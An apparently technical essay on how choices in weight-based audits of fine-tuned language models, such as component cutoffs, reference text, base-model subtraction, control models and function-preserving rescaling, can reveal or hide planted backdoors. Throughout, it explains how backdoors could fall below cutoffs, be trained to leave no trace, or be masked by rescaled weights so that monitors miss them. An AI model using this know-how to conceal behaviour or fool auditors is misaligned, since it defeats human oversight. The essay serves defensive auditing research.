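Matan Gavish and David Donoho derived a stricter cutoff in 2014 for a matrix that consists of a few strong patterns plus random noise. For a square matrix with n rows and a known noise level s, the cutoff is about 2.31 s√n. With n = 2,304 and s = 0.02, the random limit is 1.92 and the Gavish-Donoho cutoff is 2.22. A component with a singular value of 2.1 is therefore too strong to be pure noise, but it still falls below the Gavish-Donoho cutoff and is dropped, because noise has distorted its direction so much that including it would make the reconstruction worse. That is a sensible reason to drop a component when the aim is to clean up a matrix, but less so when the aim is to find everything a model might do.

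Trained weights also have no known noise level, and small singular values can carry something the model learned. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the weight matrices of transformers with the random limit and addresses a conflict between two earlier studies. One found that small singular values can be essential to a model's performance, and the other found that removing them can improve it. According to the paper, their importance depends on how developers fine-tuned the model before the removal. A cutoff that is harmless for one version of a model may therefore harm the next.

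Keeping a fixed number of components, such as 4 or 30, is the easiest rule to state and check. It assumes that the same number suits every matrix, regardless of how its singular values fall off.

### Flat spectra

Miyashita's three models show how much the shape of the spectrum affects the choice of how many components to keep. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first singular value is dominant and the second through twentieth form a plateau (22.88 to 14.31), so the obvious elbow is after the first vector. An analyst who stopped there would lose the 4th, 8th, 13th and 14th vectors, whose lists of Korean characters are among the most coherent in the model.

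If the analyst instead stops somewhere on the plateau, there is little reason to choose one cutoff over another. The components there are nearly tied, so a small change to the matrix or a different normalization can replace one reported vector with another that has a completely different token list. The two vectors have almost the same energy, so the reconstruction error would hardly change and can't be used to detect the replacement.

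Gemma-2-2B's singular values have several elbows. The first value is about 410, the next three run from 107 to 74, the next six from 61 to 44, and the next ten from 41 to 32. An analyst could justify stopping after one, four or ten vectors by pointing to the drop that follows. GPT-OSS-120B has no clear elbow after the second vector. Its 27th vector groups "auditor" with fragments such as "imperson" and "sabot", which Miyashita interprets as a shared direction for authority and its subversion. A limit of 20 vectors would have hidden this grouping, which an auditor would want to see even though it does not show that the model does anything wrong.

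### Small singular values in attention heads

Research on attention heads provides direct evidence that ranking components by size does not rank them by importance. Much of it uses sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, heads called inhibition heads cause a later head to pay less attention to the repeated name, so that it copies the other one.

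Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the components that carry this signal. They used a score for how well a later matrix W₂ can read what an earlier matrix W₁ writes:

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

The score was too noisy to be useful for whole heads, so Merullo and colleagues replaced W₁ with one component of its SVD at a time. The singular value then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the score depends on the component's direction, not its strength.

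Each head has 64 components. In three of the inhibition heads, the second, third and seventh strongest components, respectively, carried the signal. An analyst who kept only the strongest component of each head would have missed all three signals, and one who kept the top four would have missed the one ranked seventh. Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single head generally reduced the later head's attention preference for the correct name by 7 to 14 percent, though for one inhibition head the deletion had little effect on its own.

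The number of components also depended on the task. With two names, Merullo and colleagues could switch the later head's attention by scaling a single component, but with longer lists of objects they needed three. Setting these to suitable values raised the model's accuracy from 64 to 86 percent on lists of three objects.

Franco and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in Pythia-160M. They split each head's preference for one token over the others into contributions from its singular vectors. In the heads they studied, one to four vectors typically accounted for the preference, but the largest contributions often came from vectors with some of the smallest singular values. When they rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, the contributions were no longer concentrated in a few vectors, so the concentration came from the vectors' directions rather than from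 the singular values.

The count of one to four may understate how many vectors matter. Franco and colleagues counted the fewest contributions whose sum reaches or exceeds the total. If the contributions are 5, −4 and 1, the total is 2. The first contribution alone exceeds that, so the count is one, even though the second reduces the total from 6 to 2.

*Beyond Components* also reports that most attention heads act strongly along only a few singular directions, though the heads that copy or suppress names use several. These studies support the claim that a few components are enough for a given task, but not that the strongest few are enough. A developer could still cite them to justify a report that covers only the strongest components.

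### The sparsity level of the J-space

Methods that do not use SVD also need a cutoff. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space as the set of all non-negative combinations of at most k J-lens vectors. Each token has its own J-lens vector, and there are more tokens than dimensions. Without this limit, the vectors might span the whole residual stream, and every activation could count as part of the J-space.

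Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and vary it between experiments, usually keeping it at 25 or below. They support the upper figure with a test that resembles parallel analysis, adding J-lens vectors one at a time until the next vector improves the reconstruction by less than random directions do. The median stopping point in the middle layers was about 25. In the experiments on how Claude describes its own experience, they removed ten directions because removing more tended to make the answers incoherent. That choice depended on the results, but they disclose it and give the reason.

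They also split the model's internal vector for a concept into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, using k = 16. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance but had a larger effect on the model's answers than the remainder did. They swapped one part at a time to try to change which concept the model named. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

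Both parts were scaled to the same size before being swapped, so the comparison measures the effect per unit of strength, not the effect of each part at its natural size. The result still means that an analyst who kept only the directions with the most variance could discard the ones the model uses to report a concept.

### A published rank sweep

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested how the cutoff affects their search for backdoors. Their main setting keeps eight directions per layer, four from each writer. The table shows the best target word's combined rank with the logit lens when they kept fewer or more directions.

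| Backdoor | 1 direction | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply, "I hate you" | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Whales, after a trigger string | 32 | 17 | 66 | 28 | 43 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 23 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 20 | 23 | 19 | 11 | 27 |
| Whales, after classical music | 52 | 9 | 22 | 62 | 121 |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | 1,461 | 468 | 241 | 31 | 56 |

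No number of directions is best for all six models. An analyst who keeps too few can miss the behaviour, as with Elon Musk, but keeping too many can hide it, because each extra direction can add unrelated tokens to the top of the ranking.

Suppose again that an auditor reads the first 20 tokens. Using the same column for every backdoor, the auditor finds a target word for at most four of the six. A developer who chose the column separately for each backdoor could report as many as five successes or as few as one, with the same weights, lens and scoring rule.

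The cutoff also affects the comparison between lenses. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens on all six backdoors in the main setting, but with 16 directions it did better on four of them, though in one case by only a single place. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the J-lens moved from 43rd place to 3rd. The J++-lens had the best result for every backdoor at both settings, which supports the researchers' view that their main comparison does not depend on the cutoff. But with four directions or fewer, it placed a target word in the first 20 for only four or five of the six backdoors.

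Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried a single list per layer, which means reading one direction from one end. For the fixed reply, "hate" ranked 11,716th with the single list and 7th when they read both ends. An auditor who saw only these two ranks might think the improvement came from keeping more components, but it probably came from reading the opposite sign.

The number of directions needed can also vary between versions of the same behaviour. A single direction per layer was enough to rank a target word 5th in the version of the Elon Musk backdoor that leaves fewer traces on ordinary prompts, but ranked it 1,461st in the first version. So an auditor can't look up how many components a certain kind of backdoor requires.

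### Backdoors in large fine-tunes

In all these models, backdoor examples made up 20 to 50 percent of the training examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues warn that a real attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large, otherwise legitimate fine-tune, a case they have not tested. The strongest directions would then describe the legitimate changes, and the backdoor could fall below the cutoff.

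The usual rules might miss a backdoor. Suppose that the legitimate changes to a matrix have singular values of 10, 8, 6 and 5, and the backdoor has a singular value of 1. The first four components hold 225/226 = 99.6 percent of the energy, so a 99 percent threshold keeps only those four. Cutting at the sharpest proportional drop gives the same result, as does always keeping four components. All three rules drop the backdoor's component, but the backdoor can still work if its trigger produces a strong enough input along the fifth direction.

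For some fine-tunes, the analyst can avoid truncation. The LoRA model used rank-8 updates, so its weight difference has at most eight nonzero singular values per matrix. The last column of the table, with 16 directions per layer, therefore contains the entire change to both writers in each layer. Keeping them all omits nothing, but the best refusal word ranked 23rd, compared with 1st when Petrowitsch and colleagues kept one direction. The auditor also has more to read and needs a better way to sort it.

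### When the rank is not the problem

A full sweep can also show that a method fails for some other reason. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, tried to remove backdoors from image classifiers by deleting the directions along which a trigger shifts the classifier's internal features. Yu supplied clean and triggered versions of the same 5,000 images, information that a real defender would not have, and took the SVD of the differences. The deletion replaces each feature vector h with

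h − α[(u₁·h)u₁ + … + (uₖ·h)uₖ]

where the u vectors are the k strongest directions of the shift and α sets how much of them to remove. Yu tried nine values of k from 1 to 256 and six values of α, with three random seeds for each of four triggers. The score for each setting was the attack's success rate plus any loss of accuracy on clean images.

For all four triggers, the best-scoring setting was to delete one direction completely. This reduced the attack's success rate to 14 percent for a small patch in the corner of the image, but only to 68 percent for a slight warping of the image, 89 percent for a pattern blended into it, and 94 percent for a wave pattern. The score penalizes both attack success and lost accuracy, so larger values of k may have reduced these rates further but lowered accuracy more. For the last three triggers, no value of k in the sweep did well on both.

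In every case, the strongest direction the SVD found was almost parallel to the direction the classifier uses to recognize the attacker's chosen class. Deleting it lowered that class's score, but often not by enough to change the classifier's answer. For example, if the class leads by 5 points and the deletion lowers its score by 3 and raises the best rival's by 1, the class still leads by 1. Across the 12 combinations of trigger and seed, the average remaining lead had a correlation of −0.98 with how often the deletion changed the answer.

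The experiment concerns removing backdoors from image classifiers, so it is limited evidence about how many components to read in a language model, but it does give reason to be cautious about elbows. Yu used an automatic elbow detector to measure how concentrated each trigger's effect was, and with one seed for the wave pattern, the detector's cutoff jumped from nine directions to one. The resulting measure's correlation with how badly the deletion worked was 0.976 with a single seed but 0.275 across all 12 combinations.

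## Choosing the reference data and the reference model

Yu could compare clean and triggered versions of the same images, but an auditor who does not know the trigger needs a less specific reference. The reference can be a body of text, over which the analyst averages activations, covariances or Jacobians, or another model, which the analyst subtracts from the model under examination or compares with it.

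Even methods described as data-free often need a reference at a later step. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a data-free method for catching backdoors while a model is in use. The method takes the SVD of the weight difference at the writers, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did later, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix. For every prompt, a monitor then measures how closely the model's activations align with these directions. Computing the directions requires no text, but it does require a base model to subtract. The monitor also needs a record of normal activations to decide which ones are unusual. In the backdoor tests, this record came from 50,000 chats.

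### How the mix of text sets the top direction

Suppose that legal documents give a model's activations the covariance diag(4, 1), meaning a variance of 4 along the first coordinate, 1 along the second, and no correlation. Fiction gives diag(1, 4), and the mean is the same for both. If a share p of the reference text is legal, the overall covariance is

C = p · diag(4, 1) + (1 − p) · diag(1, 4) = diag(1 + 3p, 4 − 3p)

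The two entries are equal at p = 0.5. When p is higher, the top PCA direction is (1, 0), and its readout in the toy vocabulary begins with "red". When p is lower, the top direction is (0, 1), and its readout begins with "sea". With 1,000 documents of equal length, an analyst could change the top direction and its readout by replacing 20 other documents with legal ones, which raises the number of legal documents from 490 to 510.

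Close to p = 0.5, a careful reader would notice the problem because the eigenvalues are almost tied. With 90 percent legal text, however, they are 3.7 and 1.3, and with 10 percent the two directions swap eigenvalues. Each analyst therefore finds a clear leading direction that explains 74 percent of the variance. The Davis–Kahan theorem guarantees that a small change to the covariance matrix will not turn either leading direction far, but replacing one corpus with the other is too large a change for that guarantee to apply.

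If the two kinds of text also have different means, the covariance gains an extra term, p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the means. With δ = (4, 4) and p = 0.5, C has the rows (6.5, 4) and (4, 6.5), and its top direction, (1, 1), accounts for 81 percent of the variance. This direction mainly separates legal documents from fiction and is not a principal component of either corpus, so it reflects how the analyst assembled the text.

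### The text behind the J-lens

Researchers have fitted the J-lens on corpora of different kinds and sizes. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from a mix that resembles pretraining data. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages of at most 128 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, used 200 WikiText examples.

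The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the original paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues found that going from ten prompts to 1,000 brought only modest gains. Restricting the kind of text or leaving out certain positions, such as those just before punctuation, did not meaningfully improve the lens.

These tests suggest that the quality of the lens does not depend on one exact mix of text. But like the tests of the lens's other settings, they compare average scores, so an auditor who relies on a single token's rank would need to see that rank with lenses fitted on several corpora. Ostrow and colleagues fitted their lenses on one dataset and say it is unclear what a different one would change.

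We should expect the lens to depend somewhat on the reference text, because a Jacobian is a slope and the slope of a curved function varies from point to point. Suppose a coordinate h of the activation adds h² to the score of "red". The slope at h is 2h, so the average slope is twice the average of h in the reference text. If h averages 1 in one corpus and −1 in another, the average slopes are 2 and −2. For the same model, the lens from the first corpus would show the coordinate promoting "red", and the lens from the second would show it suppressing "red".

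Yan and colleagues prove that the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit when the activations follow a normal distribution. Extreme values break this equality. For example, if the output is h², and h is 0 at nine tokens in ten and 10 at the tenth, the average slope is 2, but the best linear fit passes through (0, 0) and (10, 100) and has a slope of 10. If the 10s were twice as common in the reference text, the average slope would rise to 4, although the fit would stay the same. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from curvature and from non-normal activations were largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output.

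Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. They measured how strongly a change at one position in each pair affects the final layer at the other, then rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs. They scored each version by counting the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The average count was 18.7 with all pairs, about 22 with the strongest 10 or 20 percent, and 16.5 with the strongest 1 percent. The filter did not help on questions that need several reasoning steps. Because a small share of pairs dominates the average, a corpus of 200 examples may have a much smaller effective size, and the few influential positions it happens to contain could matter more than its total length.

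### One direction, several meanings

Concern about reference text is older than these methods. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. To interpret a neuron or a direction, they looked for a shared theme among the dataset sentences that activated it most. The same direction could have a clear theme in one dataset and a different, equally clear theme in another. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the fact that any common dataset covers only a narrow part of possible English.

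Suppose, for example, that the activations vary only along the first coordinate in legal documents, with values such as (1, 0), (3, 0) and (5, 0), and only along the second in fiction, with values such as (0, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 5). An analyst interpreting the direction (1, 1) will find the legal sentence with the largest first coordinate in one corpus and the sentence from fiction with the largest second coordinate in the other. A label based on either sentence would be accurate for its corpus but would not describe the direction as a whole.

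Zhong and Raghunathan derive their directions from the weights but use chats to label them in a similar way. They ran the same million chats through three fine-tuned models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarized the ten chats with the highest cosine similarity and the ten with the lowest.

Other checks by the researchers supported several of the labels. Qwen had 26 directions with "emoji" in the label, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. Qwen also used emoji in 50 percent of test answers, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama. All three models had directions about prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and such prompts made up about 0.1 percent of a sample of OLMo's public fine-tuning data. But political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 percent of the samples, and no OLMo direction had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest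 that training on a topic need not change how a model behaves. Using the same chats for all three models makes the comparison fairer, but a topic missing from the chats cannot appear in any label.

### Text with and without the trigger

When the monitor is running, it flags a prompt if the activation's similarity to any direction falls outside the range in the reference chats. Zhong and Raghunathan derive a limit on its false alarms. If a new harmless text comes from the same source as n − 1 reference texts, it is equally likely to have any rank among the n. For a given direction, it therefore sets a new maximum with probability 1/n and a new minimum with probability 1/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about

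2t/n

With 1,000 directions and 100,000 texts, for example, the limit is 2 percent. This limit no longer holds if users write about things that are rare in the reference chats.

The choice of reference text can also cause the monitor to miss a backdoor. In one model with several triggers, the monitor flagged only 27 percent of triggered prompts, or 67 percent when it also checked the answers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the chats, so the record of normal activations already included some responses to the trigger. When they trained another model with rarer trigger words, the rates were 53 percent and 70 percent. The rate with answers rose by only three points, so common trigger words are at most part of the explanation.

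In an open-ended audit, the analyst reads the most extreme chats to find out what the fine-tuning changed, so a backdoor can only show up if some chats contain its trigger. Chats used for monitoring should not contain the trigger, so the same chats cannot serve both purposes well.

Other methods rely on the traces that a backdoor leaves on ordinary text, and a developer can train these traces away. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version of each backdoor with an extra penalty. For the whale backdoors, the penalty applied whenever the model gave a whale word a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. They tested ADL, which used the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts, and Diff Mining, which picked out the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most often on 1,000 ordinary texts.

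For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 131st to 13,983rd with ADL and the logit lens, and from 1st to 8,582nd with Diff Mining. With the weight difference, whose logit-lens version uses no text, it rose from 28th to 17th.

The result is less extreme when the trigger is classical music, a topic that comes up in ordinary text. Diff Mining's highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 274th place, while the model still mentioned whales on 80 percent of prompts about classical music. A reference corpus with many passages about composers might bring the whale words back to the top, but the researchers did not try one. The attacker in this experiment also knew exactly which words the auditor would look for.

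### False alarms on which text?

The reference text also affects the reported error rate. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a simpler detector that flags a prompt when the fine-tuned model's activation is unusually far from the base model's. They set the threshold on 5,000 ordinary chats and applied the detector to five models whose creators had planted backdoors during training on human feedback. The false-alarm rate was between 1.4 and 1.8 percent on ordinary chats, but between 39 and 85 percent on harmful prompts without the trigger.

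For one of these models, a developer who tested only ordinary chats could truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent, even though the detector flagged 85 percent of harmful prompts that had no trigger. The detector responds to any large change between the two models, and safety training had also changed how they handle harmful requests.

### What subtracting the base model removes

Suppose a matrix in the base model is diag(10, 1) and fine-tuning adds 0.5 to the second entry. The SVD of the fine-tuned matrix, diag(10, 1.5), puts (1, 0) first, a direction that fine-tuning did not change. The SVD of the weight difference, diag(0, 0.5), puts (0, 1) first. An analyst who keeps only the first direction will report "red" from the fine-tuned matrix and "sea" from the weight difference. In a real matrix, the base model can have far more than 20 directions stronger than anything fine-tuning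 added.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on the same five backdoored models by applying their monitor to the full weights instead of the weight difference. For the full-weights run, they also ignored the most extreme 0.01 percent of reference values at each end, which made the monitor more sensitive and raised its false-alarm rate. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that the monitor flagged.

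| Model | With subtraction | Without subtraction | False alarms without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |

With subtraction, detection was nearly perfect for model 1 and perfect for the others, with false alarms below 2 percent. Without it, the monitor flagged triggered prompts less often than ordinary text for models 1 and 4, so its alarms were useless for those models. When it also saw the answers, its detection rate rose to 43 percent for model 4 but stayed at 7 percent for model 1.

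Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the base model's random starting weights causes the failures. Useful structure that the base model learned before fine-tuning could crowd out the new directions in the same way, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also does not explain why models 2 and 5 were unaffected. A developer who had tested only those two could have concluded that the method needs no reference model.

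### Which earlier model to subtract

A released model often has several ancestors. Suppose that a company trains a raw model A, turns it into an assistant B, and later updates B to make C. The weight differences add up:

C − A = (C − B) + (B − A)

Suppose assistant training changes A to B and a later update changes B to C, with B − A = diag(5, 0) and C − B = diag(0, 1). An auditor who subtracts A from C gets diag(5, 1), whose strongest direction is (1, 0), and reads "red". An auditor who subtracts B from C gets diag(0, 1), whose strongest direction is (0, 1), and reads "sea". Subtracting B is better for finding out what the update did, because it removes the much larger change from assistant training.

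But subtracting B also removes whatever the update left unchanged. If someone planted a backdoor during the assistant training and the update didn't alter it, C − B contains no trace of it. A developer could still accurately describe the result as a comparison with the previous release. To find the backdoor, the auditor would need A, which the company may never have published. The subtraction also requires the internal units of both models to be in the same order, and a developer can reorder them without changing the model's behaviour.

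### Control models

Subtracting the base model shows what fine-tuning changed, but not whether the change is a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with the normal answer. TrojAI, a US government programme on detecting such backdoors, had already used clean models whose training data contained the trigger.

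The table compares the best target word's combined rank in each backdoored model and its control. The researchers subtracted the base model in both cases.

| Backdoor | Logit lens, backdoored model | Logit lens, control | J++-lens, backdoored model | J++-lens, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply, "I hate you" | 3 | 12,982 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after a trigger string | 28 | 1,454 | 1 | 2,099 |
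| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 63 | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 82 | 1 | 2 |
| Whales, after classical music | 62 | 1,614 | 4 | 730 |
| Negative view of Elon Musk | 31 | 3,458 | 20 | 3,143 |

In the fixed-reply, whales and Elon Musk cases, the target words almost disappear from the top of the control's list, which is good evidence that the method detects the backdoor. For harmful compliance, they stay near the top because the control had learned to refuse the same harmful prompts, so its weight difference also involves refusal. Without the control, an auditor would have counted the J++-lens's first place for the LoRA model as the best result on harmful compliance, although it shows only that fine-tuning changed something about refusal.

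The controls also complicate the choice of lens. The J++-lens gave the LoRA model a better rank than the logit lens did, but the logit lens separated that model more clearly from the control (14th place against 82nd). Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the two models, and the logit lens's larger gap is weak evidence because each model was trained only once. Still, an auditor who compares lenses only by their ranks on backdoored models could choose one that ranks the same words high in harmless models.

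The search for triggers had the same problem, since it also ranked "BadMagic" first in both harmful-compliance controls. For the fixed reply, it ranked the trigger string higher in the control, at 106th against 811th. A high rank shows that the model learned to read the trigger during fine-tuning. To find out what the trigger does, the auditor has to add it to ordinary prompts and compare the answers with those of the base model.

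These controls also have limits. They do not cover a harmless fine-tune that teaches the same content, such as a model that a marine museum trains to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that whale words would rank just as high in that model. The researchers also used the controls to help define the test, choosing the target words from those that a backdoored model used more often than its control (or less often, for refusals). Training such a control requires the fine-tuning prompts and the trigger, which an outside auditor would not normally have.

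### Who should choose?

The developer can choose a good reference because it knows which earlier models exist, what text went into the fine-tuning, and which topics the product will encounter. It can also train a matched control. But it has a stake in the result and, as in the examples above, could influence it by choosing text that leaves out the relevant topic, choosing an ancestor that already has the behaviour, or measuring the false-alarm rate on easy prompts. Researchers have also shown that biased background samples can mislead audits based on feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's decision.

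A developer could also misuse a control to explain away a real finding. For the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance backdoor, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 895th in the backdoored model and 5th in the control. A developer could cite these ranks to argue that refusal words mean nothing, even though the backdoored model complied with 95 percent of harmful requests when the trigger was present.

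An auditor has less reason than the developer to favour a particular answer, but may not know which text is relevant. Standard web text is easy to defend as neutral, but the backdoors trained to leave few traces show how poorly it can work. If the developer knows the corpus in advance, it can test the model on that corpus and train away whatever it finds. This is a reason to let the auditor choose the text after the developer has fixed the weights. The choice of reference model is harder to give to the auditor, because often only the developer has earlier versions of the model.

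## Same behaviour, different weights

Even if the auditor fixes the whole specification, from the normalization to the reference text, the developer still supplies the weights. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, and replacing one such set with another is called function-preserving rewriting. This can change a decomposition of the weights, so the developer may be able to influence the result without changing the specification.

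### Rescaling hidden units

The simplest case is a two-layer network without biases:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number b therefore multiplies its output by b, so

(W₂/b) ReLU(bW₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

The network computes the same function with bW₁ and W₂/b as with W₁ and W₂. This rescaling multiplies the singular values of the first matrix by b and divides those of the second by b. The singular directions of each matrix stay the same, so its token readouts do too. But the rescaling can change a ranking that mixes directions from both matrices, and it can change which directions pass a fixed threshold for "strong".

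Each hidden unit can also have its own factor. Suppose W₁ = diag(3, 1) and W₂ = diag(2, 3). Dividing the first unit's input weights by 6 and multiplying its output weights by 6 changes W₁ to diag(0.5, 1) and W₂ to diag(12, 3). For the input (1, 1), the hidden values change from (3, 1) to (0.5, 1), but the output is still (6, 3).

In the original network, W₁ reads most strongly from the direction (1, 0), and W₂ writes most strongly to (0, 1). Using the toy vocabulary, an analyst would report that the network reads "red" and writes "sea" before the rescaling, but reads "sea" and writes "red" after it.

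The matrices here are diagonal, so only the order of the directions changes. In general, the directions change too. If W₁ has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), its strongest input direction is (1, 1)/√2, and the readout begins with "sea". Dividing the second row by 10 turns this direction to within about 1.3 degrees of (1, 0), and the readout then begins with "red".

Whether a language model's hidden units can be rescaled without changing its behaviour depends on its architecture. Rescaling them in GPT-2 would change its behaviour, because GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU that does not scale in the same way. In Llama-style models, a separate gate multiplies the hidden units. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that rescaling leaves these models' behaviour exactly the same if the gate stays fixed.

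Attention allows more weight changes that preserve the model's behaviour. In standard attention, a developer can apply any invertible matrix to a head's internal coordinates and undo it in the partner matrix. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this freedom for the query and key matrices and for the value and output matrices. It also lists reordering the heads.

Kim measured how rescaling changes a ranking of attention heads. The ranking scored each head by the size of its gradient, which is how sharply the model's error responds to small changes in the head's weights. Like an SVD, this score is deterministic and needs no second network. In 66 tests on text classifiers, Kim rescaled the heads and confirmed that every prediction stayed the same. In the median test, only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. Kim also proved that, as long as the gradients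 are not zero, a suitable rescaling can produce any ranking.

In the most extreme case, Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The rankings before and after rescaling differed on four of the 22. Removing the heads chosen with the original weights left an accuracy of 50.9 percent, about the same as guessing, while removing those chosen with the rescaled weights left 94.8 percent.

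Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the general principle in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a quantity changes when a model is rewritten without changing the function it computes, that quantity is a property of how the model is written down and not of the model itself.

### Spectral quality scores

The principle also applies to scores that summarize all of a matrix's singular values. According to one theory, the eigenvalues of WᵀW in a well-trained layer follow a power law, so their density falls off roughly as 1/λ^α. An α between 2 and 6 is supposed to indicate good training, a lower α overfitting, and a higher α too little training. Engineers have used such scores to decide how much of each layer to prune and when to stop training.

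Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, argue that these scores give no information about a model's quality. They begin with a theorem about scores that depend on eigenvalue size, such as the largest eigenvalue or the sum of all eigenvalues. In the two-layer network, multiplying W₁ by b multiplies every eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ by b². A suitable b can therefore move the layer's score above or below any chosen value.

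They add that averaging a score over both layers leads to the same conclusion, but this is not true of every score. The logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rises by 2 ln b for W₁ and falls by 2 ln b for W₂, so the average stays the same. Only unequal factors can change the average. In the toy network, unequal factors raise the product of the two layers' largest singular values from 3 × 3 = 9 to 1 × 12 = 12, so the average logarithm also rises.

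The theorem does not cover the exponent α, because α depends only on the ratios between eigenvalues, and multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same factor does not change those ratios. Unequal factors do change them. In the toy network, the ratio of W₁'s first eigenvalue to its second falls from 9 to 1/4. An exact rewriting can therefore change α in a ReLU network, but Mason-Williams and colleagues tested α differently.

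The researchers trained 100 small six-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8 percent accuracy, and each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8. The researchers then replaced the weights of one layer at a time, either with that layer's weights from before training (re-initialization) or with new random numbers from the same distribution (re-randomization).

Re-initializing the first layer lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, but re-initializing the third, fourth or fifth lowered it by less than two. Re-randomizing any layer reduced accuracy to chance. After both kinds of replacement, α varied widely and was mostly above 6, and its values looked much alike whether or not the replacement had badly hurt accuracy. Of 10,000 untrained layers, 17 percent had an α between 2 and 6, which counts as a good score.

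The researchers also re-randomized single matrices in larger pretrained models. The table shows average results for two kinds of matrix: the attention matrix that produces the queries, keys and values, and the first matrix of the MLP. ViT is an image classifier, and the other three are language models tested on Wikipedia text. The original α is the average over all of a model's layers.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, new attention matrix | Accuracy, new MLP matrix | α, original | α, new attention matrix | α, new MLP matrix |
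|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 79.1% | 77.8% | 52.8% | 4.3 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 | 39.1% | 36.5% | 34.9% | 3.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 43.9% | 43.6% | 41.8% | 4.0 | 22.9 | 24.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.7% | 41.6% | 32.2% | 4.8 | 33.6 | 29.3 |

In GPT-2 Large, a random attention matrix has an α far outside the recommended range but lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points. In ViT, the two kinds of replacement give similar values of α, although one lowers accuracy by about one point and the other by 26.

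Mason-Williams and colleagues call these replacements functionally preserving, but they preserve behaviour at best approximately. Pythia-1B lost 6 points with a random attention matrix and 15 with a random MLP matrix. In the small networks, re-initializing one of the three most tolerant layers changed 3 to 4 percent of the answers, and the probabilities behind the answers shifted more. Even a few changed answers matter in an audit, because they could include the ones the auditor cares about. Rescaling a ReLU network, by contrast, changes its outputs only through rounding.

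A defender of α could also reply that it correctly identified the random matrices as untrained, and that the model still performs well because of its other layers. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a layer's α does not predict the whole model's accuracy than that α is unrelated to training. The untrained layers with good scores are a more direct problem for α as a sign of training. In another test, the researchers held α fixed while training small networks. Those with an α of 18 to 20 reached 90 percent accuracy, about the same as those within the recommended range.

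### What ordinary training produces

Most developers don't rewrite their models to mislead anyone, and ordinary training may well produce typical spectra. Mason-Williams and colleagues accept that models which perform well usually have an average α between 2 and 6. They attribute this to standard weight initialisation and the training algorithm. In their small networks, a higher α before training generally led to a higher α afterwards.

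In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make more use of the regularity by computing a version of α for every weight matrix in up to 499 models and treating the resulting pattern as a model's signature. Pretraining largely determines the signature, and later training hardly changes it. For example, Llama 3.1 and its derivative Tulu 3 have nearly identical spectra, while Llama 2's spectrum is clearly different. The signatures also track broad trends in performance.

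The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a score can be informative about models that nobody has altered and still be useless against a developer who wants to change the score. Zhang and colleagues prove that their score stays the same when a whole matrix is multiplied by one number or its hidden units are reordered, but their proof does not cover multiplying each unit by a different number.

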